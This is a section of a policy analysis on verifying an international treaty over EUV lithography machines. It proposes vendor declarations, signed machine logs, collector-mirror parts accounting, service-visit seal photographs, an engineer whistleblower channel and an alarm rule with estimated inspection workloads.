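A government can threaten an engineer or deny them access, so an inspectorate would do better to collect records that its own inspectors could check. Service work already produces several kinds, including relocation contracts, machine logs and shipping records for parts. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for using them in a treaty, so the time limits and many of the numbers in this section are assumptions.

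Five arrangements look practical. In order of how much they demand of the engineer, starting with the least, they are vendor declarations, signed machine logs, accounts of spare parts, a short check at each service visit, and a protected channel for reporting suspicions. A treaty would not have to start with all five. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Declarations and logs would be the obvious first step because they require almost nothing new from engineers.

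### Vendor declarations

ASML would tell the inspectorate whenever it sold, moved, took back or retired a machine, and give its serial number and location. This would show how many machines should exist and where, but not whether they were still there or what they were being used for.

Inspectors would compare the vendor's list with each state's declaration and visit a sample of the machines. They could also check ASML's declared sales against what it tells investors. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025 and plans to ship more than 60 in 2026, according to OC3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). If it had declared only 47 sales to inspectors for 2025, it would have had to explain the difference or give its shareholders a false figure as well.

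Retirements are harder to follow. ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* says the company refurbishes around 30 machines in a typical year, all of them DUV so far, and can resell them to other customers. A machine removed from one country's declaration may therefore start work in another, so it should stay declared wherever it goes until somebody destroys it. Owners can also sell old machines to each other without telling ASML, and a state could deliberately lose track of one by selling it through a chain of dealers. The treaty would have to require owners to declare these sales.

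Chipmakers would object that the list reveals their expansion plans. ASML might not object much, since it has already shown the US government a document that lists its EUV machines by location, according to Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*.

### Signed machine logs

A small sealed unit in the scanner could record every hour whether the scanner was running and roughly how many pulses of light it had fired. The unit would sign each entry with a secret number stored inside it, and the inspectorate could check the signature with a matching public number. Each entry would also contain a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so the inspectorate could tell if anyone had deleted or changed an old entry.

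The log would need to be short, because an inspectorate could not make sense of all the data the machines generate, and chipmakers would not hand it over. ASML (2026) says its machines generate terabytes of data, and it is testing AI on error logs and service records because they are too unstructured to analyze easily. One line an hour from each of the 314 EUV machines would produce about 2.75 million lines a year, which an ordinary laptop could check.

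A valid signature proves that the unit produced the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true. An owner might feed the unit false signals, or leave it running on imitation signals after the scanner is gone. Inspectors could test for this on an unannounced visit by asking the operator to run a certain number of wafers and then looking for them in the log. They could also compare the log with the fab's electricity use and the wear on parts. ASML should not keep copies of the secret numbers, because anyone with them could forge entries.

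Chipmakers would object more strongly to logs than to declarations, because pulse counts reveal how much they produce. The unit could report only whether the machine was used heavily, lightly or not at all, but inspectors would then miss small understatements of output. A one-way connection, which sends data out but lets no commands in, would address China's worry that ASML could switch the machine off. ASML's engineers would still want their ordinary two-way connection for remote repairs, so the log would need a separate line.

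### Accounts of spare parts

An inspectorate could also track a part that every EUV machine needs and that regularly wears out. The best candidate is probably the collector, the mirror that gathers light from the exploding tin droplets. Tin gradually builds up on it until it reflects too little light. Laser Focus World's *Multilayer mirrors enable next-generation EUV lithography* describes it as the most expensive consumable in the light source and very slow to manufacture. Its size and weight also make it hard to smuggle. *LPP collector mirrors* (Feigl, Perske and colleagues, 2013) describes collectors for an early ASML model that were more than 66 centimeters across and weighed over 40 kilograms.

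ASML's light sources now typically run for "well over a year" before they need a clean collector, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. Silicon Canals gives a figure of roughly once a year. If the average is 15 months, the declared fleet should use this many collectors a year:

314 machines × 12 months ÷ 15 months ≈ 251

The number of collectors replaced each year normally varies. If each of the 314 machines has an independent 80 percent chance of needing a new collector in a given year, the standard deviation of the total is √(314 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 7. Any total between 237 and 265 would be unremarkable. A hidden machine would use an average of 0.8 extra collectors a year, so a state could run more than a dozen hidden machines before the total looked odd.

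Uncertainty about the average is a bigger problem, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Collectors a year |
|---|---|
| One every 15 months | 251 |
| The same, with one hidden machine | 252 |
| The same, with 60 more declared machines | 299 |
| One every 12 months | 314 |
| One every 18 months | 209 |

The interval also depends on how heavily a chipmaker uses the machine. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 machines each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, while ASML had shipped 181 machines of the same family by the end of that year. Some of the others had only just arrived, but many must have been used much less.

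The number of pulses is therefore a better measure of wear than calendar time. Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a forum summary of a company talk, gives a 10 percent loss of performance after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of nonstop firing. That is compatible with an interval of more than a year if the source fires only part of the time and collectors have improved since 2021. Chipmakers can also keep using a dirty collector for longer by exposing each wafer more slowly.

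Counting parts that wear out faster would make a hidden machine easier to notice. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) reports that an EUV machine's droplet generator, which supplies the tin, ran for more than 700 hours on average. At that rate, five machines running all year would need about 60 refills or replacements, and a hidden sixth would need about 12 more. If the yearly count normally varied by about √60, or 8, two or three years of records might reveal the sixth machine. But ASML was by then already introducing a source that could take on tin while running, so counting droplet generator refills and replacements would now be less useful.

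Tracking individual collectors would work much better than counting them. Each would have a serial number, and engineers should remove a worn one whenever they install a new one. Suppose a regional depot starts the year with 6 spare collectors, receives 40 and ends with 8. Engineers must have installed 38, so 38 worn ones should have come back. If only 37 did, the inspectorate would know from the serial numbers which one was missing and which machine it came from.

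These accounts should balance, apart from breakages and collectors in transit. If a worn collector takes three weeks to reach a repair center, about 14 will be in transit at any time. An owner could claim that a missing collector was in transit, so the inspectorate would need to set a deadline for each return.

**Surpluses and shortfalls.** If a fab used more collectors than its logs could explain, it might be running its machines harder than it had declared, supplying a hidden machine, or replacing collectors from a bad batch. A shortfall could mean that machines stood idle, that a new type of collector lasted longer, or that the fab was getting collectors from somebody other than ASML. Inspectors should investigate a single missing collector sooner than an odd annual total, which has many innocent explanations.

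The inspectorate would have to count worn collectors as carefully as new ones. Feigl and colleagues stripped and recoated a used collector without any loss of reflectivity, so an owner could report a worn collector as scrap and then have it recoated for a hidden machine. The owner could also send it to a laboratory for study, since Gilli and colleagues think that physical access to EUV equipment could at least speed up learning about components.

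An inspectorate could also check a machine's log against the wear on its used collectors. At the rate in Chen's summary, a collector should lose about 5 percent of its performance over 100 billion pulses. If the log recorded 100 billion pulses but the collector had lost 20 percent, the machine had probably run much more than was logged, though a badly adjusted source could also explain the wear. Germany's national measurement institute mapped the reflectivity of Feigl and colleagues' collectors at 3,360 points, so the inspectorate could have a laboratory test a few collectors each year. It would need a separate standard for each model, because wear per pulse fell by three-quarters over three generations of machine, according to Fomenkov's figures.

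An owner could defeat the accounts by reporting false breakages, stockpiling collectors before the treaty began or finding another company to recoat them. ASML's repair network also complicates the accounts. In 2023 it had local centers in the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China, according to *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra* (Middleton, 2023). Engineers would have to record serial numbers, which they probably do already, but ASML and its suppliers would object to opening their stock records. Chipmakers would also object, because a fab's use of parts reveals roughly how busy it is.

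### A serial number and a seal

At each service visit, the engineer would photograph the machine's serial plate and its numbered, tamper-evident seals, and send the pictures to the inspectorate. The seals should go on the unit that keeps the signed log, and on joints that nobody undoes except to take the machine apart. Seals on many of the machine's covers would soon be useless, because the engineer has to open those covers for repairs.

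The photographs would show that the machine was there and that the log unit was still attached. To stop people from reusing old pictures, the inspectorate could send the engineer a random code on the day of the visit to include in each photograph. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of seals themselves and replace some of them, as the IAEA remeasures a sample of an operator's drums.

Someone could still counterfeit a seal, or remove a machine's serial plate and keep it for use in photographs. A fab could also break seals on purpose and claim they were accidents, so often that inspectors stopped caring. The inspectorate should therefore treat every broken seal as a reason to visit, and record how often each fab breaks them. If one fab broke four in a year and similar fabs broke none, accidents would be an unlikely explanation.

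Engineers might resent the extra task, but it would take only a few minutes and would not require them to judge anyone. The inspectorate should pay for their time, just as a central pool paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial. Chipmakers would object mainly to the camera, but they might accept one that could photograph only at very close range.

### A protected channel

Only people can report something that no form or sensor covers, such as an unfamiliar scanner behind a new partition. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. They say these methods have strong precedent and can help verify claims about chip production. A protected channel would let an engineer report a suspicion to the inspectorate without going through a manager.

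Inspectors could check a tip by visiting the fab or looking for signs of the same violation in the logs and parts accounts. But they could not tell whether a year without tips meant that nothing was wrong or that the engineers were afraid to report. A state could intimidate likely informants, or send in false tips until inspectors stopped taking the channel seriously.

The inspectorate could make informants harder to identify by interviewing every EUV engineer in private for half an hour each year, whether or not the engineer had anything to report. With 600 engineers, this would take about 38 working days. Because everyone would attend, employers and governments could not tell from attendance who had talked. However, if inspectors then went straight to a hidden module that only two engineers had seen, the government would strongly suspect those two.

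This channel would raise chipmakers' strongest fears of leaks and governments' strongest fears of spying, and ASML would worry that customers would blame it for every surprise inspection. It requires the most from engineers, but it is the only one of the five channels that could reveal a violation nobody had thought to look for.

### Moving a machine between two fabs

Suppose a chipmaker moves an EUV machine from Fab A to Fab B. ASML's relocation service would produce much of the paperwork even without a treaty. The table shows how each record should change.

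| Stage | What should happen | What would bring an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | The chipmaker and ASML separately notify the inspectorate | Only one of them does |
| Shutdown at Fab A | The log ends on the planned day, and an engineer records the seal and the serial numbers of the main modules | The log ends early, or a module is missing |
| Departure | Fab A's declaration changes to "in transit," and shipping papers list the crates | The crates leave without a change in the declaration |
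| Arrival at Fab B | Fab B declares the machine, and an engineer checks the crates against the list | Fab B does not confirm arrival by the deadline |
| Restart | The same log unit starts again at Fab B | The log does not restart by the deadline, or the modules have changed |
| Afterward | Spare parts for the machine go to Fab B | Parts still go to Fab A |

The most serious mismatch would be a machine that Fab A had removed from its list and Fab B had not added. An inspector should then visit both fabs immediately. It would also matter if both fabs listed the same machine, because a state could use the extra entry to hide the loss of another machine.

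A serial plate would not be enough to identify a machine during a move. Middleton says that ASML designs its machines in modules and tries to use the same parts in different systems, so a chipmaker could keep the best modules and send the plate on with older ones. The engineer would therefore record the main modules before shutdown and again after the restart.

The weakest part of the procedure is the long gap in the log between Fab A and Fab B. Silicon Canals says that a machine fills roughly 250 crates and takes months to install, and the log could not show where the machine was during that time. Inspectors could seal the crates at Fab A and check the seals at Fab B. The two visits would take eight person-days and cost about €37,000 at the scanner model's rates, which is very little compared with the machine's value of at least $150 million.

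### The alarm rule

If the log stopped without an approved reason, or a fab refused to let an engineer in, the inspectorate would send inspectors within a set time. It would not need proof of cheating or a complaint from an engineer. ASML already monitors its EUV machines for interruptions, abnormal activity and connection problems, according to an internal ASML presentation described by Tom's Hardware.

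Under one possible rule, the inspectorate would contact the fab and the vendor within a day. They would have until the seventh day to restore the connection or let the engineer in. If they failed, inspectors would arrive by the fourteenth day. A state that stole a machine would therefore have at most two weeks before inspectors found the empty space, unless it also faked the log or kept the inspectors out. Monthly visits reveal a missing machine after 15 days on average and a month at worst.

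The alarm rule could let quarterly visits detect a missing EUV machine about as quickly as monthly ones, even if no engineer ever reported a machine missing. This weakens the case for weekly reports from engineers on EUV machines. Engineers would still matter because they would check the seals that protect the log. They would matter more for detecting modifications, which do not necessarily interrupt a log, and for older machines that have no connection.

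Without the seven-day grace period, responding to network faults could take inspectors more time than monthly visits. If each EUV machine lost its connection for more than a day three times a year, the inspectorate would receive 942 alarms. At four person-days per visit, responding to them all would take 3,768 person-days, compared with 2,880 for monthly visits. With the grace period, if only 2 percent of the faults lasted beyond a week, inspectors would make about 19 visits, which would take 76 person-days. The log unit could also store its entries during a fault and send them afterward, so a short interruption would leave no gap in the record.

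A fault at the vendor could cut off the logs from every machine at once. TweakTown's *EUV lithography machine leader ASML struck by IT outage* describes an outage that disrupted the company's facilities around the world but was quickly resolved. If a longer one cut off the whole fleet, visiting all 60 sites would take 240 person-days. Sending the logs directly to the inspectorate would make more sense, because they would not depend on ASML's computers. The inspectorate should also have a second way to receive them, because its own network could fail, and a state planning a theft might attack it.

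Broken scanners would cause many more false alarms if the log unit drew its power from the scanner. High-NA machines, the newest EUV scanners, still have unusually long interruptions. ASML aims to have them available 90 percent of the time by the end of 2026, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*. Even then, a machine would be down for about 36 days a year. The unit therefore needs its own battery so that it can keep reporting that the scanner is present but not running.

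Commercial disputes are harder because they can last for months. A chipmaker might refuse to pay for a repair, and ASML might withdraw its engineers until the chipmaker paid. The inspectorate should send its own inspectors every month until service resumes, without trying to decide who is right, since a government could stage a dispute to keep engineers out. That would take only four person-days a month at an average site, but the inspectors would have trouble finding modifications without the engineers' help.

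The rule could also give ASML an unfair advantage in a dispute with a chipmaker, because withdrawing its engineers would cause inspectors to visit the chipmaker. To prevent this, the treaty could require ASML to keep checking seals for the inspectorate even after it stopped doing repairs. The chipmaker would have to let ASML's engineers in to check them.

Inspectors should describe these visits as routine, since most of the alarms that prompt them would have innocent causes. If every alarm looked like an accusation, governments would press the inspectorate to excuse more of them. Fixed deadlines would help it resist that pressure, because an official who wanted to spare an ally embarrassment would have to break a written rule.

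### Using the engineers' skills without their reports

Engineers could help inspectors during visits instead of filing reports between visits. An inspector would choose which part of the machine to look at, and the engineer would open it and explain what was inside. IAEA inspectors already rely on plant staff to operate equipment. The inspector would write the report, so the engineer would be less likely to break secrecy laws or anger customers.

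The best time to inspect the source would be during a planned collector change, when it is already open and an inspection might not delay production. In Fomenkov's figures from 2019, a change took 28 hours on the model then in use and less than 8 on its successor. If one inspector spent two days at each of 63 changes a year, a quarter of the expected total, the inspections would take 126 person-days. However, the other parts of the machine might stay closed, and an owner who knew when the change was due could remove a forbidden module beforehand.

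The engineer could also mislead an inspector who knew little about scanners. Bringing an engineer from another fab would make collusion less likely, but the inspectorate would still depend on ASML to understand the machine.

The inspectorate could reduce its dependence on vendors by hiring former service engineers. If they did half of the 960 person-days of quarterly visits each year, and each spent 50 days a year in the field, the inspectorate would need about ten of them. Finding ten should be possible, even if China's EUV project is trying to recruit some of the same people.

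An engineer recruited from ASML might go easy on former colleagues or know the secrets of a customer's rival. A waiting period of, say, two years before inspecting ASML's customers would help with both problems, because friendships fade and production settings go out of date. But the engineer's technical knowledge would go out of date too. Roadmaps from Fomenkov and from Maas and colleagues show a new standard EUV model about every two years from 2017 to 2023, so an engineer who waited two years could return one model behind.

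A shorter general wait, with a longer ban on visiting fabs where the engineer had worked, would probably be better. The inspectorate could use the wait to train the recruit in inspection methods. It should also require its engineers to sell any ASML shares and not to work for the company for some time after leaving the inspectorate. An inspector who hoped to return to ASML might be reluctant to embarrass it.

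Neither alternative would save much inspection time, because someone from the inspectorate would still have to travel to the fab. But a former engineer beside an open machine would be much more likely to spot a forbidden module than an ordinary inspector looking at a closed one. The inspectorate would also have its own experts to judge the logs, the worn collectors and anything ASML's current engineers told it.
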